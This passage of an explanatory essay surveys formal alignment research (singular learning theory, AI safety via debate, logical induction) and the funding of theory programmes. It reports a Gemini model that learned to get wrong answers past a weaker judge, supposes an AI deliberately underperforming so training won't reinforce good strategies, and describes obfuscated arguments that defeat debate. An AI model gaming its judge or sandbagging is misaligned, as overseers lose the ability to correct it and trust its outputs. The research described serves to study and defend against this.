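The formula implies that a learner can switch solutions as it gets more data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 20, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.102 and a λ of 5. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,184 and 1,066, so the learner selects the simpler solution. With a million examples, the free energies are about 100,276 and 102,069, so it selects the more accurate one. The switch comes at around 85,000 examples.

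### From λ to an experiment

Mathematicians know λ exactly only for some fairly simple models. Edmund Lau and colleagues made it possible to estimate for other networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). They start from a trained network and take many small training steps with random noise added and a pull back towards the starting weights. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss during these steps − loss at the start).

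In a flat region, the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 11.

The exact results helped check this method. Miki Aoyagi had worked out λ for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested the estimator on such networks with up to 100 million parameters and found it accurate. Timaeus, the nonprofit that did most to bring the theory into alignment, then maintained a Python package called devinterp that does the sampling. Its users need a trained network, some data and time to tune settings such as the step size, but they don't need the algebraic geometry in Watanabe's proofs, which would take most engineers months to learn.

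In a 2025 study, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues used the estimator to follow a small language model with about three million parameters through 50,000 training steps. They divided the run into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off or changed direction. The model had learned common pairs of words by about step 900 and longer phrases by step 6,500. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000 it developed induction heads, components that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text. The loss fell throughout the run, while the estimate rose in the earlier stages and then fell slightly between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Someone watching only the loss could easily have missed the boundaries between stages. The researchers still needed other measurements to find out what the model was learning in each stage.

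People outside Timaeus have also extended the work. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves bounds on λ for networks closer to those used in practice. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) applies the local coefficient to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, whereas Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learning. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* offers a rival measurement that needs only a few samples, while the usual estimator can take many passes through the data.

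### Doubts about what λ explains

Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise (give good answers on new data). A learner prefers solutions with a low λ, but λ depends on how the parameters encode functions. Someone could design an encoding in which a table of random answers takes up an enormous region of parameter space. The formula would then correctly predict that the learner favours the table, even though the table would be useless on new data. To explain generalisation, we also need to know why the functions that take up a lot of parameter space in real networks tend to work in the real world.

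Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, gave part of an answer in 2024 by studying models whose parameters encode programs for a Turing machine. A low λ in these models goes with a kind of simplicity, but also with tolerance of errors, so it isn't the same as having a short program. This makes Skalse's missing link more plausible but doesn't establish it for ordinary networks. A more modest defence of λ is that it can help researchers notice changes during training, even if it doesn't explain generalisation.

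In 2025 the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argued that interpretability researchers often neglect the precision at which they study a network. Precision matters for λ because λ is defined in the limit of tiny changes in loss, while the estimator uses larger ones. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to w = 0 the second term dominates, so the true λ is 1/2. At changes in loss well above 0.00000001 the first term dominates, and an estimator will give something near 1/4. An experimenter can reasonably reply that 1/4 is more useful, because no one trains a network precisely enough to notice the difference. But the estimate then depends on a choice of scale, and Watanabe's theorem no longer directly guarantees what that estimate means.

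So far λ is a research tool. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 under the name Sequent. Resolution describes Timaeus's work as one of the few agendas to connect pure theory to applications at billion-parameter scale, but admits that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

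### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human who couldn't answer it alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, supported the idea with an analogy to complexity classes, which group problems by the computation they require. They replaced the human with a fast algorithm and asked which questions it could settle:

- Working alone, it can settle questions in P, the class of problems with fast algorithms.
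- If a powerful AI proposes a solution and the algorithm checks it, it can settle questions in NP, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists.
- If two powerful AIs take turns to attack each other's claims, for a number of turns that can grow with the size of the question, it can settle everything in PSPACE. These problems need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

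For example, suppose Alice is counting the primes among the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million). She states the total and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime to decide who wins.

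The proof is two sentences long and relies on a textbook theorem, so a complexity theorist could follow it in minutes. Irving and colleagues warned that the complexity arguments were only analogies. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they considered an empirical question. They ran one small experiment, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

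The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Beth Barnes showed in 2020 why this matters. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the factors. Her opponent, Bob, therefore knows she is lying but can't say which range contains a factor. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument, and she had seen people produce such arguments in experiments.

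Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then points to a faulty step, and a human needs to make only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also checked one of the main theorems in Lean, a proof assistant. However, someone has to produce the complete argument, in a form that people could check if they had the time.

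### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that the debaters expand only where they disagree. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and her gain is proportional to his error.

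In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and one of them contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 1% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one. Bob is then off by only one percentage point, so her obfuscation now gains her almost nothing.

Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by casting slight doubt on every part, so Alice needs an argument whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it. If two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4, so a 1% error rate in the studies gives at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If only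 50 of 99 studies support it, a single mistake can overturn the majority, and the same error rate gives up to a 50% chance.

The theorem's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training would find it.

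The main theorem in the first version was wrong. Three complexity theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, already knew the relevant mathematics and had time to check it. They found that the definition of stability didn't support the proof, corrected it and became co-authors. Two of them had outside funding, Li from a grant to Scott Aaronson and Xun from a national institute for machine learning.

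They also recognised ρ as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) used this to design a simpler game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive or randomly picks one part to examine further, using probabilities he can calculate. Suppose each claim splits into 99 parts, ρ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. If Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing her.

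Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Theorists who want a faster method will therefore have to assume something about how people judge.

Other theorists published follow-up papers in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* studies how little of a debate a judge has to read. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* shows that an impossibility result about keeping the AI's solution hidden from the judge also applies to debate. *How to Avoid Debate* looks for a method that uses a single AI, partly because debate needs two well-matched systems with the right incentives. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central and that the complexity results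 leave it out. This is a lot of follow-up for a formal alignment result, and much of it is critical.

### What experimenters took from debate

Experimenters have mostly used the debate game without the later theorems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model was trained only to satisfy the judge, it learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each solution largely prevented this.

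| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. A gain of two percentage points is small, but the model also kept its accuracy as training continued, which matters more on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy and stop training at the peak. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long criticism.

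These debates had two or three turns and didn't split problems into parts or use probabilities. The result supports the 2018 proposal but doesn't test prover-estimator debate, even though Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both. Li and colleagues also point to large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. That resembles debate, but its developers may not have got the idea from a theorem.

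Experiments without training have had more mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic raised weak judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and tasks, and didn't help in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that would matter a lot, because companies want to use AI judges to save people's time.

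The theorems themselves have found a use in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined a company using a slightly superhuman AI for its own research. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
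2. A system that plays this well is wrong only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps errors rare after deployment.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The debate theorems support the second claim, assuming that human judgements are reliable enough and useful arguments are stable. If either assumption fails, the AI will often fail to win approval for correct answers. The first claim could fail if the AI deliberately avoids good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, one of which uses singular learning theory. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

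*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater could follow the rules and still do harm by revealing information it shouldn't. None of the debate theorems rules this out, because they are about reaching correct verdicts.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, including conjectures that are provable but not yet proved. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted a theory for reasoners that need sensible probabilities before they have found a proof.

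*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the market idea behind logical induction. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount.

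About one in ten statements of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" seems to be true, for digits too far along to calculate quickly. If the market kept pricing shares in these statements at 20 cents, a trader could start with $10 and repeatedly stake a small part of its money on selling them, gaining about 10 cents a share on average. It could never lose more than its $10, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents.

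The criterion has many other consequences. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it can check the statements themselves, and develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. Proving so many results from one condition is elegant, which probably explains much of the expert reviewer's enthusiasm.

The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. List all efficient trading strategies in a fixed order, and on day n consider the first n of them.
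2. Give each a budget, with smaller budgets further down the list, and reduce any trade that could exceed it.
3. Combine all their trades into those of one large trader.
4. Search for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, whichever of the statements turn out to be true.

Each strategy must adjust its trades continuously as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The large trader's total profit stays limited, and so do the losses of each strategy inside it. No single strategy can then make unlimited profits, because the others would have to lose an unlimited amount to offset them.

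### Why almost nobody runs it

The fourth step alone makes the algorithm impractical. If the day's trades involve only ten statements and the algorithm tries prices one cent apart, there are 101¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁰. A more efficient search would help, but the number of statements and strategies keeps growing.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. If each strategy's budget is half the previous one's, the forty-first strategy has less than a trillionth of the first one's budget, and a pattern that only it can spot would take an extremely long time to affect prices. A guarantee about the distant future is little help to someone who needs a probability for a conjecture today. They can get one from a language model in seconds, though without any guarantee.

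Theorists have made more use of logical induction. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach from beliefs to decisions, with hypotheses bidding for the right to make each choice. Logical induction is also part of the background for infra-Bayesianism. Its follow-up has come mostly from people working on idealised reasoning, several of them with ties to MIRI. Its authors may have wanted this, since they set out to describe good reasoning and didn't offer a practical tool, but it means that hardly anyone uses the theory in practice.

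### Comparing the three

| | Singular learning theory | Debate | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something a user can compute | An estimate of λ for a trained network | A verdict that can serve as a training reward | Probabilities, at an impractical cost |
| Software | The devinterp package | Ordinary training software with two roles and a judge | No widely used program |
| People who already knew the mathematics | Some statisticians and algebraic geometers | A large community of complexity theorists | Logicians and computer scientists, who knew parts of it |
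| Who paid to connect it to AI systems | Timaeus, now partly within Resolution | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI | MIRI paid for the theory, but no one funded a comparable effort to apply it |

The number of people trained to read a result seems to have affected how much theorists followed it up more than how much experimenters used it. Few people knew Watanabe's mathematics, but the estimator let experimenters work without it. Far more people had the training to read the theory of debate, and they found an error, simplified the method and proved its limits. Experimenters could have trained models to debate without any of this follow-up work.

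The link also depended on particular people. Geoffrey Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI before becoming chief scientist at Resolution. Brown-Cohen worked on both the theorems and the training experiment. Murfet knew the algebraic geometry and chose to apply it to neural networks. Like Roth and Peranson in the medical match, they understood both what the theory required and what the practical system allowed. Logical induction also had capable theorists, but they had no comparable system to connect it to.

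Institutions are now paying for more of this work. UK AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund to which OpenAI committed $7.5 million. UK AISI also lists among its advisers a computer scientist who supports alignment methods with provable guarantees. Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million and plans to combine debate, singular learning theory and other formal programmes in one organisation.

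Three cases can suggest why some results get used, but can't prove it, especially when we choose the cases knowing how they turned out. Logical induction lacked a fast algorithm, software and funding for applications, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. Causation could also run the other way, since people write software and fund applications for theories that already look useful. Debate and singular learning theory start from trained neural networks, which companies already have and want to understand or control. Logical induction answers a question about ideal reasoners that few engineers were asking, so even a fast program for it might have gone unused.

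## What low engagement does to people, money and ideas

Low engagement could sustain itself. If few people read a formal result, few will build on it, and funders will see little sign that anyone wanted it. The researchers then get fewer grants and write fewer posts. Some leave, so fewer people remain who could read the next result.

Separate research programmes could make this worse. Suppose 12 researchers are spread evenly over 6 programmes, each with its own concepts and notation. Each researcher then has one colleague who can properly judge their work, compared with 11 if they all shared a programme. If one researcher leaves, the field loses only a twelfth of its staff, but the other person in that programme has nobody left who can properly judge their work.

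A loop like this can level off before it ends in collapse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme loses 10 readers, and that the resulting loss of money and output drives away another 5. If each further loss is also half the previous one, the total loss approaches 20 readers (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …). If each loss caused another at least as large, the programme would shrink until nobody was left. Nobody seems to have estimated which case is closer to the truth for alignment research.

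### MIRI's turn away from research

MIRI looks like the obvious example, since it started agent foundations, grew, and then gave the work up. According to its 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

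Agent foundations became MIRI's main research in 2013. Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support for MIRI in 2017, but that year MIRI moved its main effort to new, more engineering-heavy projects. MIRI said in 2020 that these newer projects had largely failed, but that wasn't a verdict on agent foundations. It kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 and didn't try to expand it. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

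In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities because it thought alignment researchers, including its own, had made little progress and were very unlikely to make enough in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so an international agreement to halt development looked less hopeless.

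MIRI didn't mention a lack of readers among its reasons. Low engagement may have contributed indirectly, since a theory usually advances more slowly when few people work on it. But MIRI was also pessimistic about the rest of the field, much of which had plenty of readers. It thought most alignment researchers weren't addressing the main difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares even believed that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Given these views, they would probably have made the same decision even if MIRI's papers had been widely read.

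Some staff disagreed. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to draw on its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, according to MIRI's newsletter. MIRI had considered hosting the team as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against it. In the comments on the newsletter, a MIRI staff member wrote that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would be better off somewhere that believed in their work.

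MIRI now does very different work. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily commentary on AI news that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction.

The team's members had trouble finding new jobs or funding. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant yet. Dealing with MIRI's decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took more. He asked readers for monthly donations, but one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of donors at the highest tier then available to earn a salary. A group called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and got relatively little. This is good evidence that theorists who lose their funding do less research, which is one part of the loop.

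Demski also said from experience that a lack of readers can harm research. He had worked under MIRI's policy of keeping most results private, and thought it had slowed the work significantly because secret research gets less feedback. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His experience isn't quite the same as being ignored, since outsiders never had the chance to read that work.

### Whether money follows readers

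If grants depended on visible interest, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) would probably struggle to get them. Its two members, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor), work on the learning-theoretic agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher. She raised nothing and received no comments.

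But she also reported in her application that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from MIRI, several charitable funds and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. By mid-2026 the group had funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that pays Kosoy's salary. Institutions with staff to assess the work kept funding it even though small donors showed no interest.

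Resolution is an even stronger counterexample. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part alone is almost 29 times the $3.75 million that MIRI got in 2017 from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy. But the funder may still have been following uptake, since some of the money will pay for experiments and Resolution's founders had worked on debate and singular learning theory, which experimenters were already using.

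That explanation works less well for agent foundations. By September 2026, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat had joined a new team at Resolution, along with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Resolution hired Garrabrant even though hardly anyone runs logical induction, his best-known result. Still, the former MIRI researchers had taken about two years to find such an institution.

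Gillen shares much of MIRI's pessimism. He thinks most AI safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it is generally more important. But he still sees value in making gradual progress on the theory. So people who agree that time is short can still disagree about whether to fund agent foundations, given the small chance that it helps.

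Another worry is that funders rely on personal trust when few people can judge the work. In 2017 one anonymous review had a large influence on MIRI's grant. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant only six weeks after their first conversation, so it probably relied heavily on what it already knew about the founders. That may have been sensible, since Irving and Murfet have long records, but newcomers without such records would find it hard to raise money this way. Nobody seems to have checked whether reputation matters less in empirical work.

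### Vocabularies, rediscovery and errors

The best evidence of harm to ideas concerns private vocabulary. In April 2025 Kosoy announced the paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* on LessWrong under the name "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". The paper extends a mainstream theory about how much reward a learner must give up while it is still finding out what works. Kosoy explains that "robust" here means the same as "infra-Bayesian". A learning theorist would probably search for "robust" and a forum reader for "infra-Bayesian", so each could miss what the other had written.

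The paper also showed a close connection between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction. Its algorithm forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then acts on them. By then, infra-Bayesianism had been public for more than four years and logical induction for more than eight. We can't tell whether a shared vocabulary would have helped people find the connection sooner, because someone still had to find the proof.

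Discussion of infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong has declined. The forum's page for the subject shows 62 comments on the 2020 introduction, 24 on a long 2021 post about infra-Bayesian physicalism (how an agent should reason about a world it is part of), and 4 and 2 on Kosoy's two announcements of new papers in 2025. Votes fell much less, from 115 points for the 2021 post to 77 for the April 2025 paper. The comparison is a bit unfair to the recent work, since the 2025 posts are short notices that link to papers elsewhere, but it suggests that people continued to approve of the programme after most had stopped discussing it.

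Repeated rediscovery is harder to find. In one clear case of rediscovery, debate theorists came up with a measure of sensitivity that complexity theorists already had, but this was an overlap with a neighbouring field, and newcomers from that field soon noticed it. There seems to be no documented case of separate alignment programmes repeatedly proving the same theorem.

There is also no well-known case of a serious error surviving for years because nobody read a formal alignment paper. This is only weakly reassuring, since we wouldn't know about an error that nobody had found. Outside theorists caught the mistake in prover-estimator debate, but most formal papers haven't had such readers.

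It is also unclear whether neglect drives theorists towards experiments, and nobody seems to have counted how many have moved. Turner is probably the best-known theorist to turn against his own theorems, but they had been widely discussed, and he rejected them because he doubted their relevance. People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to carry on with roughly what he had been doing. Resolution claims that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all empirical, and that researchers who join with other plans find it hard not to switch to urgent work. This is plausible, but Resolution competes with those companies for staff.

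### What theorists gain from working alone

Some theorists like the freedom that comes with low engagement. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that he has no advisers, teammates or outside commitments, so he can drop a problem as soon as it stops seeming valuable. He also doesn't have to follow fashions or meet paper deadlines.

A commenter asked how anyone would know whether he was making real progress. Another replied that demands for quick feedback push researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. The second commenter gave the example of Einstein, who noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. The first commenter agreed that this was a danger but thought alignment researchers still had to look for faster feedback.

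Einstein, like Gallager, was chosen as an example in hindsight because he succeeded, so he is a poor guide to the average case. The argument works better for a few theorists with unusually good judgement than for a whole field, and it is hard to identify those theorists without feedback.

Low engagement with theory may also leave more people for work they can test. Altair noticed that the three-month research projects that led to papers mostly had an experiment at their centre. A beginner can train a small model, measure something and write it up even if the result is surprising. Altair stays in agent foundations because he thinks he is better at theory, but he believes that one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining him. If he is right, many people who ignore agent foundations are making a good choice.

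### Efforts to rebuild a readership

Altair has since tried to train more theorists. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he describes a $60,000 grant that paid four fellows $25 an hour. In about 1,000 hours they wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The fellows spent most of the first three months learning the background, so he extended the fellowship by four months. That is a long time to spend on background, though once trained, they can use the knowledge many times.

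The fellows each chose their own project, which kept them motivated. But Altair found he couldn't keep up with four technical projects, and he thought the fellows collaborated less as a result. Even in a group of five, then, members can have hardly any informed colleagues. Still, the programme has since produced some follow-up. Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025 and extended the world-model theorem in 2026.

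The ILIAD conferences bring larger numbers of theorists together. Iliad, which organises them, planned for more than 100 people at the first in August 2024, and its *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) gave a figure of 150 to 200 for the third in August 2026. Attendance is free, and participants can propose and lead their own sessions. Topics include singular learning theory, agent foundations and debate, so people from programmes with different vocabularies can explain their work to each other.

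Iliad has also started training people. It ran an intensive course in April 2026, and Gietelink Oldenziel announced three more groups of fellows to start before the end of the year. The second conference produced the proceedings that the Alignment Journal used to test its reviewer abstracts. All this shows that mathematical alignment research has an audience. Nobody seems to have published how many participants later extend the work of someone they met at these events, though it would be useful to know.

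In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute looked outside the field for experts "who may never have considered this topic before". Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the project's priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, then economics and game theory.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful projects share about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead one project with colleagues, studying how to design rules and information for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Like the designers of the medical match, they are working on something a developer can control.

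Not all 60 projects are formal, and it is too early to say whether the grantees will read one another's work or stay in the field when the money runs out. UK AISI had expected to take new applications in summer 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it plans other academic grants. A mathematician would want to know that there will be funding afterwards before spending months learning about alignment.

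Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wants theorists from different programmes to work in the same building because, if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have very few exchanges before it arrives. In the invented example, this would mean moving all 12 researchers into one office, which would help only if they also learned each other's notation.

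Resolution acknowledges that it may leave beginners with fewer people to learn from, because it will hire mostly from the small pool of experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers later.

### Theorems from AI systems

Proofs have become much cheaper. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI used a model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 at list prices, not counting any problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI also published versions of the solutions for the Lean proof assistant.

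About a year and a half earlier, Altair had tried to pay people to write the proof of the good regulator theorem in Lean. Several people were interested, but he gave up because the work looked far too expensive for what it was worth. An AI system could probably do it cheaply now.

Checking that theorem in Lean would remove any doubt about its proof, but the main problem is that the theorem proves less about models than people remember. Lean can't check whether what the theorem calls a model matches real models.

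Systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean have a similar limitation. *AIProver* (2026) presents one such system, in which Lean checks that the formal code is correct and a judge decides whether the formal statement matches the original one and whether the proof follows the original argument. Even a perfect translation can't show that the original definition was a good one.

Choosing definitions may therefore become the scarcest skill. Resolution wrote in mid-2026 that this is perhaps the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems didn't yet have as much judgement about it as the best human researchers. According to Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, similarly said that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. This is especially true of agent foundations. Altair's list of open problems begins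 with what optimisation is and what an agent is, and nobody can state a theorem about agents in a proof assistant before answering the second question.

There seems to be no AI-written proof in alignment theory as prominent as OpenAI's results in mathematics. Those results settled questions that people had already stated precisely. Alignment programmes that produce such questions are the most likely to benefit from AI soon. Research on heuristic explanations, for example, has led to conjectures in complexity theory, which an AI system can work on without any background in alignment. Gillen's team is still working out its basic concepts, and he isn't sure how much AI will help.

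Making proofs easier to produce could also worsen the shortage of readers. *Even more on AI and math* describes how a researcher used AI to solve a challenging open problem outside his exact area, and expresses doubt that there are enough people to understand all the proofs that will follow. In the earlier example, 12 researchers have one informed colleague each. If everyone writes two papers a year that take 30 hours each to read, each person needs 60 hours a year to keep up with their colleague. If AI raises output to 20 papers, they need 600 hours, or about a third of their working time. If AI explanations also make reading five times as fast, they still need 120 hours, twice as many as before.

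AI systems can do some of this reading. The debate theorists could plausibly have used one to learn that their new measure already had a name in complexity theory, and a model could also search for infra-Bayesian results under the word "robust". Isolated researchers would then get informed feedback even if no other person learned their notation.

Resolution is betting on theory partly because it expects proofs to help people screen the output of automated research. An AI system can generate far more proposals than anyone could test, and people can quickly drop a proposal if its proof fails. But Resolution expects its theories to simplify real systems, so it plans to run experiments even on ideas that have a formal proof.
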